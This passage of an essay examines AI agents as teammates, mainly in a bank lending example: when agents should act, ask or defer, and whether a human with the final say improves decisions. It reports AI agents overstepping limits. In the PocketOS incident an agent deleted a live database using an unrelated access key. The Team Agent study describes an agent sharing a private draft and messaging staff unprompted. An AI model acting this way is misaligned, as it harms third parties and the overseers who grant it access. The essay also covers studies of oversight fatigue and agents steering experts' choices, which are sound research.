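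As far as anyone knows, the agent also has nothing at stake. A human colleague who keeps leaving the hardest decisions to the officer risks her anger and a bad reputation, and even a sheepdog has food to lose. An agent that kept leaving her those decisions would lose nothing that matters to it, so it is hard to see how the officer could hold it to a claim in Darwall's sense.

Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, argue that AI can't take part in the exchange of reasons that holds a team together. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, they hold that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. In a group, someone who doesn't know the whole plan can defer to a member who does, as a sailor hauling a rope in a storm defers to the captain. Zhang and Varshney think that nobody can defer to an AI system in this way,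 because it has no consciousness and therefore no understanding of the shared purpose. They conclude that people should keep authority in their dealings with AI.

They mostly assert that AI systems lack consciousness rather than argue for it, and the practical consequences of that lack are smaller than they suggest. If the agent could explain its ranking accurately and revise it after hearing about the illness, the officer would have most of what she needs for her call to the baker, though she would still be the one who had to answer for the refusal.

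### One word for very different teams

Much of the research that might settle these questions uses the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli analysed 54 experiments from 53 papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. They grouped the experiments by how members depended on one another, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led and how information flowed, and five of the resulting groups had at least three experiments.

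| Type | Experiments | How the team works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI system advises and one person decides | Identifying dog breeds in photographs |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members have different roles and share the lead | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator on a reconnaissance flight |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person leads, but the pair must work together to succeed | Preparing orders in a cooking game |
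| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI system do the same job | Scoring goals in a video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job | Agreeing on answers in a quiz |

The most common type of teamwork is hard to distinguish from using a tool, because the person could do the whole task alone and always makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of the 54 experiments (46%) would no longer qualify if a team required an AI that has unique abilities and is seen as a teammate. Only one of the two researchers sorted the experiments, so a few might belong in a different category, but labelling photographs and scoring goals would still be different kinds of teamwork.

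When the officer signs decisions from a ranked list, the lending team resembles the AI assistant type. Findings about shared leadership in a video game may therefore be of very little use to the bank. None of the experiments had people and AI deliberately take opposing views, so a bank that wants its agent to raise objections can learn little from them. None had a leader outside the team either, such as a manager who sets the rules but reads no files.

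*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of the same field, finds that "team" may refer to a classroom or a governance process. "Trust" may mean that someone relies on the AI system, that the human members have confidence in one another, or that people have confidence in the institution that deploys the system. A bank that reads that an agent increased trust could therefore still not know which kind of trust increased, or whether anyone trusted the agent itself.

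### A proactive agent in real teams

Qadri and colleagues at Google studied Team Agent, which was much closer to what software companies now sell as a teammate. It had its own account, like an employee, and worked in a team's chats, shared documents and bug tracker, where engineers record software faults. People could ask it for help, but it could also act unprompted, for example by scheduling a meeting, filing a bug or privately messaging someone about their tone. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would engage with it as a teammate.

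More than 20 teams at a large technology company used the agent over five months. Their conversations contained over 41,000 turns, including more than 11,000 responses from the agent. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each.

Some of these users found the agent very useful. One had posted a design document that got lost in a busy chat. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document. The agent found that one, and the leads approved it. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent persuaded two people who were dominating the discussion to move to a side thread.

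Other episodes went badly. A participant told colleagues in a chat that a poster was coming along well and that they would see it soon. The agent promptly posted a link to the unfinished draft. It had access to the folder, but the participant hadn't agreed to show anyone the poster. In another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, although fixing them wasn't the vice-president's job.

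The agent also mistook debate for conflict. When colleagues were adding different points of view in a chat, it suggested a meeting to resolve them, though they were happy to continue in the chat. Another participant explained that such suggestions are worse than ordinary clutter because, once the agent has proposed a meeting, someone has to turn down a colleague even though neither of them wanted to meet.

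The agent could also make people less helpful to one another. When it replied to a request for help in a group chat, colleagues sometimes said nothing because they assumed somebody was dealing with the problem, even if the agent's reply was useless. Some participants felt watched, particularly after it sent private messages about people's tone, and a few moved sensitive conversations to chats without it. An agent in the bank's lending chat could leave a new officer without help, or discourage officers from admitting that they don't understand a file.

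These episodes count against the claim that AI can already do all of a teammate's work. The agent could search and summarise, but it often missed colleagues' unspoken expectations of one another. But the episodes don't show that AI will keep making such mistakes, because a better model might well have known that an unfinished poster is private.

Participants also disagreed about whether to treat the agent as a teammate. One said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Another team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member spoke of its "soul". The agent had tagged that team's vice-president in 16 bugs, so its mistakes evidently didn't prevent people from accepting it.

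In another case, an engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking. It replied in a private message that, as a team member, it would prefer to receive such feedback privately. "It has a feeling," a participant concluded. The reply is weak evidence of a feeling, since the developers had instructed the agent to be sociable. Shneiderman warns against a related mistake, reasoning that designers should make machines social because people respond to them socially. He calls this Nass's fallacy, after the psychologist Clifford Nass.

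### Who could tell whom what to do

Ordinary software takes instructions from one user, but Team Agent took them from whole teams. One participant compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Similarly, two loan officers could give their agent opposite instructions about income gaps if the bank hasn't settled which of them decides.

Participants disagreed about how much authority the agent should have over them. Some disliked taking directions from it, and one said people don't like being "babysat". Another said feedback on someone's behaviour was a manager's job and should never come from an agent. Others wanted it to push back more. One participant was glad it had sent a message about work that had drifted from the team's plan, and another didn't want it to be deferential, because a good project manager challenges people.

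One manager could imagine behaving badly in a team chat when no one was willing to say so, and thought it would be good if the agent spoke up. Having nothing at stake could be an advantage here, because an agent with no career to protect might object where a junior officer would stay silent. But the bank decides what the agent may object to and could switch off objections it finds inconvenient, as Evans, Robbins and Bryson would expect.

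Qadri and colleagues reject both "tool" and "teammate" as labels for the agent. Calling it a tool overlooks how much initiative, judgement and even social control it shared with people, while calling it a teammate blurs who is accountable. They propose treating it as a new kind of non-human organisational actor, with its own permissions and a clear chain of responsibility for what it does. This is sensible, but whatever the agent is called, the bank would still have to write down what it may start on its own, whose instructions it follows and who answers for the result.

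### Autonomy earned in stages

Several participants thought the agent had received too much freedom too soon. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Another compared it with a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power only after doing them well. One team followed this approach by giving the agent low-stakes work inside its own chat, where members could correct mistakes. Qadri and colleagues similarly recommend that teams start with tight limits and gradually relax them as the agent proves reliable.

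In the lending team, the agent might start by listing missing documents when an officer asks. It could later request them from applicants unprompted, and later still question an officer's draft decision. Before each step, the team would need evidence from the new kind of work, because the agent's abilities can be very uneven. A participant observed that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, a combination that is rare in people. Months of accurate arithmetic would therefore be little evidence of whether it should phone the baker.

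It can also be hard to tell whether the agent has learned from a correction. One participant asked it to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant didn't know where in its memory the change had been stored. When the vendor updates the model, the bank's earlier record may belong to a system that no longer exists. A manager would then have to repeat some of the tests, which managers don't usually do when a human colleague returns from a training course.

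Staged autonomy remains a proposal, since the study didn't compare it with giving an agent full freedom from the start. The other findings come from a single company, where employees are unusually willing to experiment with AI and staff built the agent themselves. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, but they took no part in the interviews or analysis and saw only anonymised quotations. The researchers deliberately recruited people with both positive and negative attitudes, so the interviews can't show how common either attitude was. Of the 17 participants, 11 were software engineers and four had used the agent for only a week. Reports that colleagues talked less in team chats were participants' impressions, which the researchers didn't check against the chat records.

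### What would change each side's mind

A fairer test would give similar teams the same model, either as a sociable teammate that speaks up unprompted or as a control panel that officers consult when they choose. If the control panel led to equally good decisions with fewer interruptions, defenders of AI teammates should give up the claim that treating AI as a teammate makes it more useful. If the teammate caught serious mistakes that officers with the panel missed, Shneiderman would have reason to accept more initiative from AI, though he could still object to the friendly persona.

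Researchers could also test the charge that the label hides who is in control by asking officers to say who set the agent's goals, who can read what they tell it and where they would take a complaint. If those who worked with the "teammate" answered as accurately as those who used the panel, Evans, Robbins and Bryson would have less reason to worry about transparency, though their argument about ownership would be unaffected.

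No result of this kind could show that an AI system owes its colleagues anything. To show that, defenders would need evidence that things can go well or badly for the system itself, and that it can keep a commitment even when doing so leaves it worse off. Such evidence would challenge Zhang and Varshney, whose case depends on AI having no consciousness. The bank might then owe the agent something in return, and would have to consider that before switching it off.

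## When to act, when to ask and when to step in

The agent has to choose many times a day between getting on with the work and stopping to ask. Too many questions use up the time it was meant to save, but it may do something nobody wanted if it asks too few. The officers similarly have to choose whether to leave the agent alone, watch it or take over.

### Acting, asking and waiting

Researchers still build on Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which covers systems where either the person or the software can start a task. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was middling, LookOut asked whether the user wanted to schedule one, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment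 for the user to correct. LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

The lending agent could use the same rule. Suppose the baker writes that the second shop "may have to wait a little". The agent could close the application as withdrawn, leave it open, or ask the officer, who spoke to the baker yesterday and knows what the message meant. Let *p* be the probability that the baker really is withdrawing, and let one unit of cost be ten minutes of the officer's time. Closing the file by mistake costs 9, because she has to rebuild it. Leaving a dead application open costs 1, and a question costs 0.5 and settles the matter. The expected costs are then:

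- wait: *p* × 1
- ask: 0.5
- act: (1 − *p*) × 9

The agent should wait if *p* is below 0.5, ask if it is between 0.5 and about 0.944, and close the file if it is higher. If the agent could not ask, it should close the file whenever *p* was above 0.9. Being able to ask therefore means the agent needs a higher *p* to close the file without asking, but it also waits in fewer doubtful cases.

Horvitz points out that these thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before acting. When the user is in a hurry, a missed action does more harm, so the system should act more readily. Timing matters too. LookOut's users took longer to be ready for help after a long message than after a short one, so the program learned to wait before offering it. If they ignored its question, it made an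 apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### Whose costs count

So far the example has included only the officer's time. But if the agent closes the file by mistake, the baker goes to the back of the queue and may lose the lease on the new shop. Suppose that including the baker's losses raises the harm of a wrong closure from 9 to 90.

| Probability that the baker is withdrawing | Cost of waiting | Cost of asking | Cost of acting, officer's time only | Cost of acting, baker's loss included |
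|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 6.30 | 63.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.70 | 27.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 2.70 |
| 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The agent should now close the file only if *p* is above about 0.994. At 0.97 it should have acted before but should now ask, even though it has learned nothing new about what the baker meant. If it closed 1,000 files at 0.97, about 30 would belong to people who still wanted a loan.

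Horvitz's rule is that a system should act only when acting has greater expected value "for the user" than not acting. That made sense for LookOut, whose mistakes mostly annoyed its user. In the lending team, the user is the officer, and the baker is an outsider whose losses count only if somebody includes them in the calculation. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves. An officer who was tired of questions could do the same, saving herself a few minutes a day in a way that harms applicants. Whoever sets the thresholds is therefore also deciding how much the baker's lease matters.

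Taking outsiders into account does not always favour caution. If the agent notices that the baker's lease offer may expire tomorrow, it could move the file to the top of the officer's queue. Suppose the harm from failing to do this when it is needed is 10 instead of 1. Doing nothing is then the best choice only if *p* is below 0.05.

Whether a mistake can be undone also affects whether the agent should ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result, an option that earlier work on clarifying questions had neglected. When users can make such corrections, asking first often adds nothing. If the baker could reopen a closed file with one click, the penalty for a wrong closure might be 0.4, less than the penalty for asking, and the agent should never ask. But, as with a wrong refusal,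 this works only if the baker discovers the mistake before losing the lease.

### When several agents need the same person

The example also assumes that every question is equally burdensome. In practice, an officer might oversee several agents, each working on a different application, and answering a question about one file delays answers about the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which it can search for or request from a person who is available only some of the time. It can also continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

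At some point an agent should stop searching and ask, because each failed search makes it less likely that there is anything to find. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an old email explains the gap in the baker's income, and a 50% chance that each search finds it if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the chance that the next search succeeds drops to about 21%, and after two failures to about 14%.

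An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while the officer answers and can withdraw the question if it finds the email first. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks questions by looking at one agent at a time is always best, because the right order depends on everything else in the queue. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

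The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct. Someone also has to weight each task by how harmful a delay would be. If the bank weights tasks by loan size, the baker will wait behind larger borrowers even with a lease about to expire.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The company's founder described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026). The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test version of the company's systems when it came across login details that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and did so with an access key it found in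 an unrelated file. The volume contained the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

When asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, and that it should have asked first. Its answer isn't strong evidence of what went on inside the model, which may have produced a plausible explanation afterwards. Even without that answer, the events reflect badly on the agent, because nobody had asked for a deletion and Crane could have answered a question in a minute or two.

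Most of the harm fell on people who had never dealt with the agent. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. At the time, he believed three months of reservations were permanently lost.

Railway recovered the data that Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company kept separate off-site disaster backups. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the route the agent took deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The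 loss turned out to be reversible, but not by the agent or Crane, and the recovery came too late to help the rental firms on Saturday.

Under Horvitz's rule, the agent should have asked. If a question takes five minutes and a mistaken deletion wastes 500 hours of Crane's and the rental firms' time in total, the agent should act without asking only when the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 6,000. But the rule relies on the agent's own estimate of *p*, so an agent that is wrongly certain its deletion is harmless would still go ahead.

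This is a good argument for not leaving every decision about when to ask to the model. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes that policy define which actions count as high-impact and tie them to particular tools, instead of leaving the model to infer them from the wording of a request. The agent should prepare such an action, state exactly what it will change, and wait for approval. "Delete the live database and its backups?" is a much better question than "Continue?" Crane similarly wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself.

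Railway's main remedy was to make deletions by either route wait 48 hours before they become permanent. The lending team could add a similar delay by having the agent tell the baker that it will close the application in a week unless it hears otherwise. That would protect the baker even when the agent is confident and wrong, as long as the baker reads the message.

### When a person should step in

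An officer who notices the agent doing something odd can stop it or take over. She needs only a reason for suspicion to stop it, but to take over she has to find out what it has done, what it was about to do and what it has already told the applicant. If the agent is about to send the baker an offer based on last year's accounts and she needs 20 minutes to read the file, she may not have time to correct the offer before it goes out, but she can still hold it back.

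A rough version of the rule for her is to take over when

*r* × *s* × *L* > *t*

Here *r* is the chance that the agent is making a mistake, *s* is the chance that she would fix it in time, *L* is the loss she would prevent, and *t* is the value of the time she needs to understand the case. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 10%, the loss is 90 units and she has a 50% chance of fixing it. Taking over is then worth up to 4.5 units, or 45 minutes of her time. If she has followed the agent's recent work so little that her chance of fixing the mistake is only 20%, taking over is worth up to 18 minutes, which is less than she needs to read the file. Officers therefore have less reason to start reading a file the further behind they are on it.

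Stopping can do harm as well. If the agent has told the baker that the money is coming but hasn't yet transferred it, a sudden halt could leave the baker with bills to pay and no loan. The bank needs to know at which points the agent can safely stop, and should make sure the agent leaves a readable record of how far it got.

The officer's ability to step in depends on how she supervises. She could approve each step before the agent takes it, which gives her a chance to prevent every mistake, but after a hundred harmless requests she may no longer be reading them. She could monitor the agent's work and interrupt when something looks wrong. This takes less of her time but requires her to notice a rare mistake before it takes effect. Or she could review finished files, which leaves time for careful reading and can reveal patterns, such as a tendency to close the files of applicants who write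 informally, but comes too late for anyone whose loss the bank can't reverse.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Evidence of how people choose between these methods comes mainly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent doesn't wait for permission before each action. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users who had had around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that begins when the agent starts and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

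Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to monitoring. New users have little need to interrupt an agent that keeps stopping for permission. This is plausible, and the rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who dislike handing over control may give up on the tool before their 750th session, in which case the figures partly reflect who stays.

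Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its questions increased faster than people's interruptions did. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or make a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 11% of the agent's stops were to get approval before an action, the kind of stop that PocketOS needed.

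These data cover one company's products, and Claude itself classified the sessions. They also come mostly from software development, where people can often test the result before using it. A loan officer can't test whether the baker's second shop will succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so a rise in questions doesn't by itself show good judgement about when to ask.

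Later figures make step-by-step approval look much weaker. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, and described a fatigue that sets in as they keep clicking. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

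The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. An officer who approves loan documents all afternoon has good reason to worry about it.

The result also undermines the earlier example's assumption that a question settles the matter. Suppose the officer approves 86% of mistaken closures, as the testers did with dangerous commands. Counting only her own time, the expected cost of asking when *p* is 0.7 rises from 0.5 to about 2.8, while the cost of waiting is still 0.7. Asking is no longer the best option at any value of *p*. She would have to catch more than about 56% of the mistakes for asking her to be worthwhile.

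People seem to examine plans more closely than individual requests. In the August figures, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users may reject plans more often simply because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. Still, one question about how the agent intends to assess the baker's business would probably get more of the officer's attention than 30 requests to open documents.

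However, asking the officer doesn't leave the choice entirely to her. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured a randomly assigned option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The agent's ranked list of loans may influence the officer in the same way.

Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started with an automated check by default. A second model reviews actions in place of the user, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. A future rise in auto-approval will therefore be a weaker measure of how much people trust the agent, because many users will never have chosen this mode.

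### Where the three positions would set the threshold

On the performance view, the agent should act whenever acting has the lowest expected cost, counting both the baker's losses and the officer's time. The confidence threshold for closing a file would be about 0.994, and it would fall if the bank made mistakes easier to undo. If an automated check catches more mistakes than the officer does, the agent should consult the check instead of the officer. This position is strong if the probabilities and costs are roughly right. PocketOS shows how much can go wrong when an agent's confidence is misplaced.

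On the control view, a person decides in advance which actions always need approval, however confident the agent is. The list might include deleting records and refusing a loan. Whoever writes it would have to understand the agent's weaknesses and answer for what the agent does without asking. But the experiment with the testers counts against a long list. If the officer has to approve everything, she may end up controlling very little. The control view is most convincing when it reserves her approval for a few serious actions and gives her a reliable way to stop the rest.

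On the relational view, the first question is whom the agent should ask. The application belongs to the baker, so the baker is the obvious person to ask about withdrawing it, even if the agent is 99.8% sure of the answer and would go ahead under the performance view. People often ask before acting on someone else's behalf, even when they could guess the answer, because the decision isn't theirs. But questions can also be intrusive, as they would be if the agent kept asking the baker about an illness, even if each reply improved its forecast. Google's Team Agent annoyed people with interventions that seemed helpful in theory.

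A defender of the performance view could again count deciding without the baker as another loss. If being left out is a wrong worth 1 unit every time the agent closes a file without asking, then the expected loss from acting is always greater than the 0.5 for asking, whatever *p* is. Both views would then support asking in this case, though they would still differ on where the 1 unit comes from. The relational view also gives the bank a reason to set different thresholds for two equally risky actions, such as closing the baker's application and deleting a duplicate bank statement.

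Giving notice before closing the file would meet most of each view's requirements. It creates no extra work for the officer unless the baker replies, makes the action reversible for a week, and leaves the decision with the applicant.

### How to tell whether a pause was well timed

Whether an agent paused at the right moment depends on how the work would have gone with no pause, or with one at another time. Counting pauses can't show this. Checking whether the answer changed what the agent did isn't enough either, because a question can be worth asking even if the answer is the expected one, just as it can be sensible to check the gas before leaving the house even if it turns out to be off.

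Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how the timing of clarification affects the success of AI agents working alone. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. For comparison, they ran each task with complete instructions and with the information missing throughout. They counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

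Timing mattered most when the agent didn't know what it was supposed to produce. In one set of short tasks, the agent succeeded 78% of the time when it learned the goal after 10% of the work, compared with 80% when it had complete instructions. Success fell to 50% when it learned the goal at 30%, and learning it at 70% was no better than never learning it. When the agent didn't know which data to use, the benefit of being told declined more gradually. At 90%, however, telling the agent lowered its success rate to 25%, compared with 33% when it was never told. Each of these figures comes from a small sample of at most 28 combinations of task and model.

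In a separate test of 300 sessions, three models decided for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. None of them asked about goals early enough. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better, but the method would work just as well on them.

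A bank could run a similar test on files where a delay does no harm. It could randomly vary whether the agent asks about the baker's plans before it builds a forecast, halfway through or not at all, and compare how much work the agent has to redo, how long the decision takes and how often an officer later reverses it. The bank should also check whether the agent's confidence matches what happens. For example, about 97% of the applications it rated 97% likely to be withdrawn should be withdrawn. The bank would also have to review a sample of files where the agent never asked, because a record of its questions doesn't include those it should have asked but didn't.

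Interruptions by officers are harder to judge, because nobody sees what the agent would have done next. The bank can test this by letting a copy of the agent carry on in a simulation after an officer stops the real one. If the copies usually correct themselves within a few steps, officers are stepping in too soon. If the copies usually send the wrong offer, the interruptions are worthwhile, and the bank can look at how much earlier an officer could have noticed the problem. The simulation can't show how the baker would have replied to the offer, so the bank would still have to ask applicants about that.

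## Whether a human with the final say improves decisions

A bank can promise that an officer will have the final say on every loan. Before deciding on the baker's application, she sees the agent's recommendation, which she can accept or overrule. The bank might promise this for two reasons. The officer may catch the agent's mistakes, so that fewer applicants get the wrong answer. Her involvement may also preserve human judgement, so that somebody at the bank can still assess an unusual business and notice when the agent goes wrong. If the officer kept her skills but introduced as many errors as she removed, her final say could preserve human judgement without reducing mistakes.

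### How a reviewer can add mistakes

Suppose the agent decides a share *e* of files wrongly. The officer overturns a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *w* of its right ones. She reduces the number of errors only if

*ce* > *w*(1 − *e*)

In the earlier example, the agent was wrong on 2% of 900 standard files and 20% of 100 unusual ones. Suppose the officer overturns half of its wrong decisions and 2% of its right ones.

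| Expected errors | Agent alone | Officer reviews the agent's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 900 standard files | 18 | 26.6 |
| 100 unusual files | 20 | 11.6 |
| Total | 38 | 38.2 |

The reviewer greatly improves decisions on the unusual files but worsens them on the standard ones. The agent is right so often on standard files that even her rare unnecessary corrections outnumber the mistakes she fixes. To improve on the agent's decisions there, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, compared with more than four times on the unusual files. If she reviewed only the unusual files, the team would make about 30 errors.

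When she disagrees, the bank could also send the file to a second officer instead of letting her objection reverse the decision at once. The second officer would catch some of her unnecessary corrections before they affected an applicant.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It lowers *c*, because the officer lets through mistakes that she might have caught if she had read the file on her own. Anchoring has a similar effect, because once she has seen the word "refuse", she may look for reasons to refuse.

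Experience doesn't reliably protect people from either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers used software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. In another study, researchers changed the asking prices on house listings. Estate agents' valuations followed the false prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it.

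In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines can make the human's job harder, using industrial plants where operators monitored automatic controls. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle the difficult exceptions with little practice. Bainbridge added that people are bad at watching for rare faults, because nobody stays attentive for long when almost nothing happens. And if the designers chose the machine because it decides better than the operator, it is unclear how the operator could recognise its bad decisions.

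She also noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, which their successors would never do. The same could happen at the bank. Today's officers can recognize an odd application because they have read thousands of ordinary ones, but officers who join after the agent takes over the standard files may never learn to do so.

### What the experiments found

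*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI system alone and the two together performed, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, so the results bear directly on the officer's role.

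The human–AI combinations did better than people alone but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The average difference from the better party was *g* = −0.23, a loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

The average covers large differences between tasks. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54). Two experiments with the same design illustrate this. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the combination 90%. To reach 90%, the people identifying birds must have corrected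 at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the system made, whereas those judging hotel reviews overturned more right answers than wrong ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the system. That would explain why giving people the final say worked best where they were already good at the task.

The results also depended on the kind of task, with losses when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and small gains, possibly due to chance, when they created something such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI system each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. A person writing a report with an AI system can more easily leave the routine passages to it. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each party in advance, too few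 to show whether that works better.

### Newer models, similar results

Most of the AI in those experiments classified or predicted things instead of generating text or images. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a new analysis restricted to generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, judged whether they qualified and extracted the results. The agents found 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

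Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it is −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. It also comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI system by itself. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date. The researchers checked small samples of the agents' work, and they warn that undetected errors could remain.

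More encouragingly for mixed teams, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it fits the earlier suspicion that having both parties make the same decision makes poor use of them.

If models keep improving, more decisions will be of the kind where giving a human the final say has tended to make results worse. That is a good argument against having officers review every decision, but a weaker one against having them review any, because these averages mostly give small and serious errors the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious mistakes. For example, an officer who adds a few small errors might be worth having if she stops the agent from refusing every business in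 a flooded town.

### Experts who follow an agent's lead

Error rates are weak evidence of whether the officer is still exercising judgement. The trial in which analysts chose an AI agent's preferred option 86% of the time is better evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect, to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to expand or end a policy. The specialists made four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The participants didn't know that the agent's preferences were assigned.

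The agent's randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 percentage points, which might have been due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. If the lending agent works similarly, an officer who questions only its verdict on the baker will miss most of its influence. She would need to look at earlier choices, such as which months of income it compared.

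Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who asked the officer why she refused the loan might therefore hear a sincere and sensible explanation that came from the agent.

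Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and good arguments may have persuaded the analysts. But a coin flip determined which arguments they heard, which is worrying because, as Anthropic observes in its account of the study, such decisions usually depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. The study covered one kind of analysis, and people in other jobs, such as loan officers, might be harder to persuade. Still, these analysts were specialists working in their own field, and most of them made little use of their final say.

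### How oversight wears down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. An officer who checks a risk score has one number to question. If she oversees an agent, she also has to follow its plans, tool use and messages to applicants, which come faster than she can read. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes the automated tests.

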